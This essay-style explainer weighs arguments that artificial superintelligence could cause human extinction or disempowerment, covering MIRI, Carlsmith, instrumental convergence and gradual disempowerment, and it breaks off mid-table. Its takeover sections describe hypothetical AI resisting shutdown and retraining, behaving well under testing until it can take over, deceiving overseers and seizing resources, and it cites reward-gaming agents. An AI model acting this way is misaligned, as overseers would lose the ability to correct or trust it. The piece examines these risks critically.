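# Artificial superintelligence as an existential threat, and the case for aligning digital technology with human values now

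## What is artificial superintelligence, and what is claimed about it?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual domains, including scientific research, planning and persuasion. People worried about such systems before today's AI existed. In 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that people should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage.

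Current discussions of ASI often make two claims together. The first is that an ASI could destroy the human species or replace what makes people human. The second is that people must therefore align digital technology with human values now, before the technology matures. These claims rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a scan into a diagnosis. Developers make an AI system by combining one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or content filters. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on websites or handing work to other agents. These definitions follow *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global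 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage below superintelligence, is an AI system that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary. The Singapore glossary defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive work as well as people do, which implies that it could do most economically valuable remote jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may be predicting different events.

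Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend or value. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, those people could be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Control is the ability to steer a system, and to adjust or stop it when it behaves badly. Good alignment or firm control might be enough to keep a system from doing much harm, even when the other is weak.

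An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. It also covers outcomes that humanity survives. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example, and many people could live long lives under that.

### From Good's machine to the present

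The statistician Irving J. Good gave the classic account of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

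Good thought people should build such a machine soon, and his abstract opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). No one did. The missed date does not refute Good's reasoning. If that reasoning is right, a chain of improvements could begin, but each step might be harder than the last, so how fast and how far the chain would run remains open.

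Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain at some things, such as holding a conversation. The definition compares a superintelligence with individual people, so it would take a further argument to show that an ASI would also outdo eight billion people with their laboratories and armies.

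Bostrom also estimated the brain's processing power. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, and each synapse carries about 10² signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second and treated as roughly an upper bound. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower estimate, 10¹⁴, by scaling up from the retina. On Moravec's figure, the best supercomputers would match the brain's processing power between 2004 and 2008. Software was a separate problem, and Bostrom's overall case was for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which has not yet ended.

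Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from the observation that people dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains, not stronger muscles or sharper claws. It argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of people would depend on a superintelligence, although people would act first by choosing the machine's starting conditions. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book became a best-seller with the argument that true AI might pose a greater danger than any previous technology, including nuclear weapons. The gorilla comparison by itself supports only the weaker claim that people would depend on a superintelligence, not that they would die out, since gorillas depend on people and still exist.

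Gill's (2016) editorial in *AI & Society*, *Artificial super intelligence*, moved the discussion from survival towards human judgement. Gill reported Bostrom's fears alongside two replies. Edward Geist had argued that AI could be extremely dangerous without superintelligence because it amplifies human stupidity. In his view, it could make existing weapons faster, cheaper and deadlier, and so upset the balances that keep states from using them. Another commentator, Boyd, held that the central issue was how best to divide work between people and automation, much as a jet pilot learns what to leave to the automatic systems and what to control manually.

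Gill's own questions are of that second kind. They include whether a machine should turn off a life-support system, whether people should be expected to adapt themselves to the machine, and what it is to be human in the age of AI. The editorial introduces other people's articles and raises far more questions than it answers, so it is weak evidence that an ASI would take anything human away. But it is an early sign that some scholars in the debate were worried about something other than death. Kyriakidou, a contributor to the same issue, saw part of the danger in people's own wishes, arguing that the more they use technology to overcome death, the less human they become.

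By 2023, heads of the companies building AI were publicly voicing the fear of extinction. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders at Meta did not sign. The statement was deliberately short because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its brevity also limits what readers can conclude from the signatures, since it gives no probability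 or mechanism and does not mention superintelligence or alignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have studied the problem for decades, make the case in its starkest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that people would lose the conflict. They call for an immediate halt to the development of ASI.

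As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they solve open problems in mathematics. In November, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. There is still no general agreement that any existing system is an ASI, which would have to perform far beyond the human level in virtually every domain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports consistent gaps between what benchmark scores suggest agents can do and what they do reliably in real work.

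### Two claims

The two claims can now have a more exact form.

1. The threat claim: an artificial superintelligence could destroy the human species, or replace what makes people human.
2. The urgency claim: people must align digital technology with human values, or at least seriously begin to, before the technology matures.

The threat claim and the urgency claim can each be read in a stronger or weaker way. "Could" in the threat claim may mean only that nothing rules the catastrophe out, or that it is likely enough to act on. The urgency claim is much easier to defend if it means that people should start aligning digital technology now than if it means they must finish now. It is also broader than the threat claim, because "digital technology" includes a lot of software that nobody expects to become superintelligent.

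The claim that alignment is urgent requires several premises beyond the claim that ASI is a threat. ASI must be possible soon enough to matter, work done now must carry over to future systems, waiting must make the job much harder, and there must be no better response than alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares fully accept the threat claim but reject the last premise, because they want companies to stop developing ASI. I. J. Good also feared for human survival, but he wanted the machine built early.

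A person can also accept the urgency claim without accepting the threat claim. The Singapore agenda notes that language models have played a part in suicides among psychologically vulnerable people, in some cases by confirming harmful beliefs and plans. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could see that as reason enough to align current systems now.

### Three outcomes inside the threat claim

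The threat claim covers at least three events, which differ in who is left afterwards and in what condition.

In the first, everyone dies. For example, an ASI that needs energy could cover the planet's farmland with power plants and computing centres until food runs out, without being hostile to people.

In the second, people survive but permanently lose control. For example, AI systems might run the banks, the power grid and the armed forces, and no vote, court order or engineer could change what they do. People might be healthy and well fed, and carry on their personal lives as before, but they could not decide their common future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

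In the third, people survive but lose what made them human. For example, people might let an assistant choose their work, friends and opinions for two generations, until they no longer know how to choose. So nobody would want to switch the machines off, though everyone still could. People would formally be in charge but would have lost their autonomy, which many would count as part of the human essence.

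Extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition, and so is a permanent loss of control if it drastically limits what humanity could become. Whether the loss of human essence counts depends on what one thinks people have lost, and some would call the same change progress. A dictator with an obedient ASI might rule forever, which doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. For everyone else, that would look much like loss of control, but the dictator would control the ASI, and it would be aligned in the sense that it did what its operator wanted.

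El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, do not distinguish clearly between these outcomes. They write that extinction, if it comes, will result from "unconscious optimization", in which a superintelligence treats humanity as a negligible variable. Shortly afterwards they expect "gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction", and earlier they identify the real risk as "our progressive surrender of critical thinking". These are three different futures, and "obsolescence" could mean that people are dead, powerless or merely idle.

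Evidence for one outcome does not support another, so even a good study of declining judgement has no bearing on whether a machine would kill anyone. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane support their claim about judgement with an MIT study in which people who relied on ChatGPT for writing showed less activity in brain regions associated with memory and creativity, but they concede that the fall in IQ scores in several rich countries began before AI was in wide use.

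They support the claim of extinction with a calculation instead, in which an AI with an IQ of 1000 would have a million times human problem-solving capacity, leaving humans with 0.0001% of the total. But IQ ranks people against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 1000 is 60 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with and no way to convert the score into a multiple of capacity. The percentage also comes from comparing one machine with one person. If capacities can be added, eight billion people would have 8,000 times as much as the machine.

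El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's treatment of the intelligence explosion shows a similar tension. They fault Yudkowsky and Soares for speculation because no existing architecture shows autonomous self-improvement, and they call Good's idea unvalidated. METR's finding has since weakened that objection, though the finding concerns AI that helps researchers, not a system that improves itself alone. Yet El Louadi and Ben Romdhane base their own deadline on the same idea, concluding that alignment "must be addressed before any intelligence explosion".

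They single out alignment because it concerns an AI's goals, whereas fabricated facts, bias and flattery lead only to misinformation and poor decisions. That ranking makes sense if the fear is extinction, but much less if the fear is that people will give up critical thinking, since flattery may then be one of the more serious faults. If users consulted an assistant before forming any view of their own, it could do exactly what they wanted and still leave them unable to judge for themselves.

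## How could a superintelligence destroy the human species?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has made the best-known case that ASI would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger, appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, a month before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and both of them reviewed it. The argument has four premises:

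1. AI capability will not stop at the human level.
2. An ASI would pursue goals.
3. Present methods of training would probably give it the wrong goals.
4. An ASI with the wrong goals would be lethal.

MIRI's research leaders estimate that the chance of human extinction is above 90% if governments do not intervene. An estimate that high requires great confidence in all four premises, because if each were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 66%.

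### Capability beyond the human level

MIRI takes part of its evidence from the history of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and no records of human play, and after three days it was better than any person. The rest of the evidence comes from physical differences between computers and brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can connect ten times as many chips far more easily than evolution could widen the human birth canal, which limited brain size.

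Go suits AI well because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear winner. Nobody can test a new drug that way. AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics too, but mathematics shares some of Go's advantages because a computer can check a proof. The physical argument is stronger, because there is no good reason to think that the human brain has reached the physical limit of intelligence.

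How fast AI would climb past people is a separate matter. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the growth of a system's intelligence *I* as the effort *O* that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance" *R*, which is how hard it is to improve:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

If researchers make a steady effort and a system's intelligence doubles every 18 months, its growth is proportional to *I*, so *R* must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. If the system then does the research itself, *O* also rises in proportion to *I*, and growth becomes proportional to *I*². Starting from a rate of one doubling every 18 months, intelligence would reach infinity in about 26 months. No real machine would get that far, but under these assumptions Good's intelligence explosion could be abrupt.

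In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of the paper, the last fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. If recalcitrance (*R*) rose in proportion to intelligence (*I*), the same self-improving system would gain intelligence only at a constant rate.

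A mathematical study, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. That cannot happen if every round still takes a month of training, though growth could still be faster than exponential. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is evidence that the feedback exists, but it is unknown whether the feedback will keep getting stronger.

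Thorstad's objection makes a sudden leap less likely, but an ASI could also arrive slowly. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that the danger does not depend on a rapid or sudden rise in capability. Speed does affect how much people could learn along the way. One commenter on *The Problem* complained that MIRI relies heavily on a very fast rise, and that three years of working with near-human AI would make it much harder to judge whether a takeover is likely.

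### Goals without feelings

In this argument, a system has a goal if it keeps adjusting its behaviour to bring about a particular result. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program. It plans ahead, changes its plan when the opponent blocks it, and always plays to win, though few people think it enjoys winning. An ASI would not need to be conscious to have goals either, so proof that machines cannot feel anything would not affect any of the four premises.

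MIRI expects an ASI to resemble Stockfish in this respect because long projects require it. Plans keep running into unexpected obstacles, so a system that can finish a large project must be both able and disposed to get around them. The essay linked two common remarks about ChatGPT, that it did not seem to pursue goals and that it was bad at large engineering projects. Agents now finish long software tasks, which they could not do if they gave up at the first error.

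That is weaker than the argument requires, however. An agent that repairs a program for two days and then stops has a goal, but that goal gives it no reason to influence who holds power next year. Developers might also divide work among specialised systems, none of which plans the whole. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build AI that both plans and understands power. The leading companies have since turned their best models into agents, which counts against that possibility.

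According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence would not by itself lead a machine to reject killing everyone as wrong. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose programmers want it to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win or to reduce poverty, even after it learned what people mean by "good" and "right". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, likewise writes that superintelligence does not imply "superwisdom".

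Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physical machines. Even the broad version is only about what is possible. Carlsmith notes that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all conceivable desires. Orthogonality means we can't rely on intelligence to make a machine kind, but it gives no reason to expect an indifferent machine. Any such reason has to come from how developers train AI.

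### Why training might produce the wrong goals

Developers build a modern AI by running a process that adjusts an enormous number of internal settings until the outputs score well. They do not write its goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably identify those goals by examining the resulting system. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right target, from inner alignment, the problem of getting the system to adopt it.

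Simple systems have failed in both ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent with a badly chosen target. Its reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it in a place with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its target was fine, but it had learned to pursue collecting keys, which had previously gone along with opening chests.

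MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more fundamental problem and supports this with an analogy. Natural selection favoured only leaving descendants, yet people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. An ASI might likewise end up with goals that matched its developers' wishes in training but diverged from them once it had new options.

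Thorstad accepts that an AI's goals can go wrong but doubts that they would go wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not kill anyone. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Thorstad also thinks that training on human text makes such a system less likely.

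The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an ASI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run drug trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, telling it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible research, and when Thorstad suggested giving people tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

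The test does weaken Russell's story, in which the machine takes a careless instruction literally. A system that understands what people mean will not make that mistake by accident. MIRI worries instead that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers want "without thereby having human values". Carlsmith's similar point about deception is that a capable system would know what behaviour people are looking for, whatever its own goals. Penalties for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. GPT-4o's refusal shows how the model responds in a conversation where nothing is at stake.

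Still, the objection partly weakens the analogy with evolution. Natural selection could not give early humans a concept of reproduction, whereas a language model has concepts of harm, consent and fairness before its developers start to shape its behaviour. The developers therefore start closer to their target, but how much closer is an empirical question that the model's grasp of ethics does not settle. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously, for instance.

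Engineers usually deal with such uncertainty by testing. MIRI replies that testing an AI when it cannot take over reveals little about what it would do if it could, just as watching a politician play a board game doesn't show whether they would abuse power. An ASI with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it could take over, and people would not survive to learn from the mistake. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks weaker systems would probably misbehave first, and clumsily, while people could still correct them. But Carlsmith also warns that these early failures may become rarer as systems get better at predicting what their overseers will notice, and that people could mistake this for progress.

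### From the digits of π to extinction

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The means Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The thesis lets people predict something about an ASI without knowing its final goals.

Bostrom uses, and Gallow discusses, the case of an ASI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of π. Suppose it aims to calculate as many as possible. It starts on the computers its owners gave it, but more computers would produce more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them, perhaps at first by earning money. If its owners switched it off, the calculation would stop, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to prevent them from retraining it to forecast the weather,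 because it would then calculate fewer digits.

The owners can do both of these things as long as they have power over it. They or their competitors could also build a second ASI that competed for the same chips. Taking control away from people would remove all these threats at once. If the machine succeeded, it would never have enough computers, because there is always another digit of π to calculate. It would keep building power stations and data centres, which would take up land and give off heat until people could no longer grow food or bear the climate.

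The machine does not hate anyone at any stage. Stockfish takes its opponent's chess pieces because that helps it win, and MIRI compares the ASI's attitude toward people to a builder's toward crabgrass on a construction site. MIRI gives three reasons why people might die: the ASI could take the matter and energy they depend on, remove them as rivals, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its projects.

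The π machine example depends on a goal that is never finished. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to fetch you some milk from the shop as fast as it can. It would be irrational for that agent to stockpile resources or improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk. The example also depends on the π machine having no other goal. A system that also gave some weight to people's welfare would have a reason to stop early.

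### Would a rational agent seek power?

Thorstad thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence move from a weak claim to a very strong one without justification. The weak claim, that power would help an agent reach its goals, is close to obvious. But it does not imply that the agent would seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

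Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. Suppose people know nothing about what an ASI wants, so they treat its desires as random. Each possible world *W* gets a degree of desirability *D*(*W*), independently of the others and with the same average. A rational agent then picks the act *A* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *D*(*W*) × *P*ₐ(*W*) over all worlds, where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of *W* if it does *A*. If there are only two acts, such as calculating more digits and wiping out humanity, each is equally likely to have the higher expected utility.

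With three or more acts to choose from, some biases appear. If the desirabilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ*P*ₐ(*W*)²). That is σ for an act with one certain result, about 0.71σ for one with two equally likely results, and about 0.32σ for one with ten. An act whose expected utility varies more is more often the best option (and more often the worst), so the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

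A second bias is towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent cares only about which one it gets, there is a 10% chance that the first is its favourite, and so a 90% chance that it waits. The third bias, which Bostrom had predicted, is towards keeping its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Keeping options open can even work against survival, because an agent might choose Russian roulette, which offers further choices if it lives, over a safe option that ends the game. Gallow concludes that the thesis has "some grains of truth" but does not make catastrophe the default outcome.

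Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, most ways of assigning rewards favour staying switched on. In a simplified case, shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If ten different rewards are assigned to these states at random, the highest is on shutdown one time in ten, so the agent does better by staying on in the other nine.

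Thorstad answers with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaced the shutdown state and had 90 states, with nine outside it, the same counting method would imply that ten in eleven agents would enter. If that is right, developers can make AI safe by building it a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, counting states was never a good way to predict behaviour. The theorem also concerns shuffled rewards, and training does not shuffle them.

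In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and proves that on several definitions a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But often we can't tell which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to avoid it with the first option, but has only a 5/6 chance of avoiding it with the second. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. The two agents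 would choose differently, so predicting their choices requires knowing something about their goals.

Near-absolute power is an exception, because both agents would want it. Tarsney argues that most ASIs that maximise expected utility would be tempted by a chance to gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless they were already doing very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is dangerous and rarely works, instrumental convergence predicts much less. An agent can also seek power without taking it from others, though it tends to take it from them when they want different things and will not give way.

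Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. Gallow lets the agent care about anything, including how it spends its time, so it might prefer continuing its calculations to fighting a war. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes. Both treat goals as random because they want to know what follows from rationality alone. The sceptics have the stronger case on that question, because rationality alone does not make a machine dangerous. A machine might be dangerous if it combined goals that are never finished, little concern for people, and an easy route to overwhelming power. The first two conditions depend on training, and the third depends on what an ASI could do.

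### Could it win?

MIRI asks readers to picture an ASI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win a conflict for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

Two hundred years of thought a week would not produce two hundred years of technology, though, because thinking is only part of science. MIRI itself points out that a car that goes a hundred times faster will not get the shopping done a hundred times faster, but it replies that clever people find ways to need fewer tests. The designers of space probes, for example, rely on careful planning and cheap simulations because every real trial is expensive. But those designers work with physical laws that earlier scientists had measured very precisely.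 Nobody has simulations that good for the human body or for a whole society, so an ASI might need many slow experiments in those areas.

An ASI would also depend on people for some time. Its chips need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new factories, and people run nearly all of that. If it killed everyone before machines could take over the work, it would soon stop running. Carlsmith replies that an ASI could use human labour by paying people, persuading them or threatening them. It might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling services that everybody wants. Its dependence on people therefore protects them only temporarily, and they weaken that protection whenever they automate another power station or warehouse.

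Humans would have advantages too. Carlsmith expects that by then the world will have better tools for detecting and containing bad behaviour, including some AI systems. Serious accidents could lead to recalls, laws or bans. Countries have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, after some well-known accidents, nuclear power. But copies of one AI might coordinate better than any human group, and a system running on thousands of computers would be hard to remove. Humans could also lose power without a single AI ruling the world, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person rules it.

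Scribner reports that experts generally worry about people turning very powerful AI into a weapon or losing control of it. Either could involve biological or chemical weapons, or attacks on the systems that supply power, water and food. An ASI could also ruin the conditions for human life without attacking anyone, as the π machine does. An AI used as a weapon may be perfectly aligned with whoever gives the orders, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove that danger.

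Killing most people would not be enough to cause extinction, since survivors could recover and rebuild. A hostile ASI differs from other disasters because it could remain active and prevent that recovery. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. In September 2026, Scribner wrote that AI was not yet capable of posing such a threat and would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

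### Carlsmith's arithmetic

In April 2021, Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of a similar argument. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power would help it. Carlsmith estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

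| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
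| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, but in May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising it to more than 10%, without new numbers for the separate premises. A reader in 2026 could instead treat the first two rows as certain, because companies are already building capable agents and have strong incentives to continue. The other rows then give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. This assumes that nothing people have learned since 2021 would change those four figures, which is doubtful.

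Carlsmith did not want anyone to rely on the exact number. High and low guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. Long chains of premises can also make a total too low, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. A shorter version with three premises gave 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%, but Carlsmith already had the longer version in mind when estimating these probabilities. The total leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. It may be too high, though, because Carlsmith discussed the subject mostly with people who worried about it.

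MIRI's figure of more than 90% looks extraordinarily high next to Carlsmith's estimate. Even if the first two of his premises were certain, the other four would have to average above 97% to produce it. MIRI would not fully accept this comparison, because it does not build its case from these premises and its figure assumes that governments do nothing drastic. But the gap also reflects a disagreement, since Carlsmith thinks people might well find a way to train such systems safely, or notice failures in time to correct them, while MIRI considers both very unlikely with anything like present methods.

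They also estimate different outcomes. Carlsmith's chain ends in permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. It might even happen without an attack, if people gradually handed their institutions to machines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts both outcomes under the "extinction doctrine". Arguing that disempowerment would lead to extinction requires showing that an ASI in control would have no reason to keep people alive.

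MIRI argues that an ASI might not keep people as trading partners, even if it could gain from trading with them. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker. But MIRI points out that the stronger side sometimes gains more by taking what the weaker side has. When cars replaced horses for work, people turned many of the horses into glue. Likewise, an ASI would take a field from its human workers if the land were worth more to it as a site for computers than as a source of food for them.

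But people kept some horses alive because they were fond of them, and MIRI grants that the horses' survival came to depend on that fondness. An ASI that cared only slightly about humans, far too little to count as aligned, might also keep some people alive, in whatever numbers and conditions it chose.

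## How could people lose control of their societies without any attack?

People might also lose power without being attacked, by handing over one job after another to machines that do it better or more cheaply. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI seeks power or deceives anyone and every system does exactly what its owner asks.

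### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because institutions need them. An employer has to offer pay that somebody will accept, and a dictator has to keep the police loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may restrain governments more than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

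Governments that depended on their people have still seized their property and murdered them. But this dependence has limited the abuse, because a regime that lets its farmers and soldiers starve will soon collapse. If AI did the farming and the fighting, the regime could survive without those people.

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People mostly earn money by making things for other people, so the economy mostly makes what people want. Earlier machines did not change this, because each took over a narrow task, such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. An AI that could do both might leave workers with no other tasks to move to.

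This could happen even if nobody wants it. If one company lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices, a rival that waits for a manager to approve every decision may go out of business. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI. And if students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

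Pay might rise at first. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while people still do the tasks that machines cannot, then collapse before the last of those tasks disappears, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. Later, people might live comfortably on dividends or state payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, data centre operators outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes unaffordable even though total output is growing.

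Somebody would still own the data centres, though. If a few thousand shareholders told the machines what to build, most people would have lost power to those shareholders rather than to AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, and that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. They also mention the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were human, however, so the example shows only that wealth does not guarantee lasting power.

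Ideas, customs and art have depended on people too. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of whether it benefits anyone.

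AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies have spent decades learning to cope with spam and social media addiction. An AI system could test many versions of a conspiracy theory and keep whichever spread best, long before people learned to recognise it. Still, as long as people are the audience, their tastes affect which ideas survive. The most extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a culture that AI systems produce mainly for one another, is much more speculative than the loss of jobs.

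### A government that stops depending on taxpayers

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, and this has sometimes pushed them to share power. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in public education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. A state funded by oil revenue has less need to listen to its citizens. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

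AI could put an ordinary country in a similar position. Imagine a government that raises $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on people's pay and spending. Then AI takes over most of the work, and most of the revenue now comes from the companies that run the AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's pay and spending | $80 billion | $10 billion |
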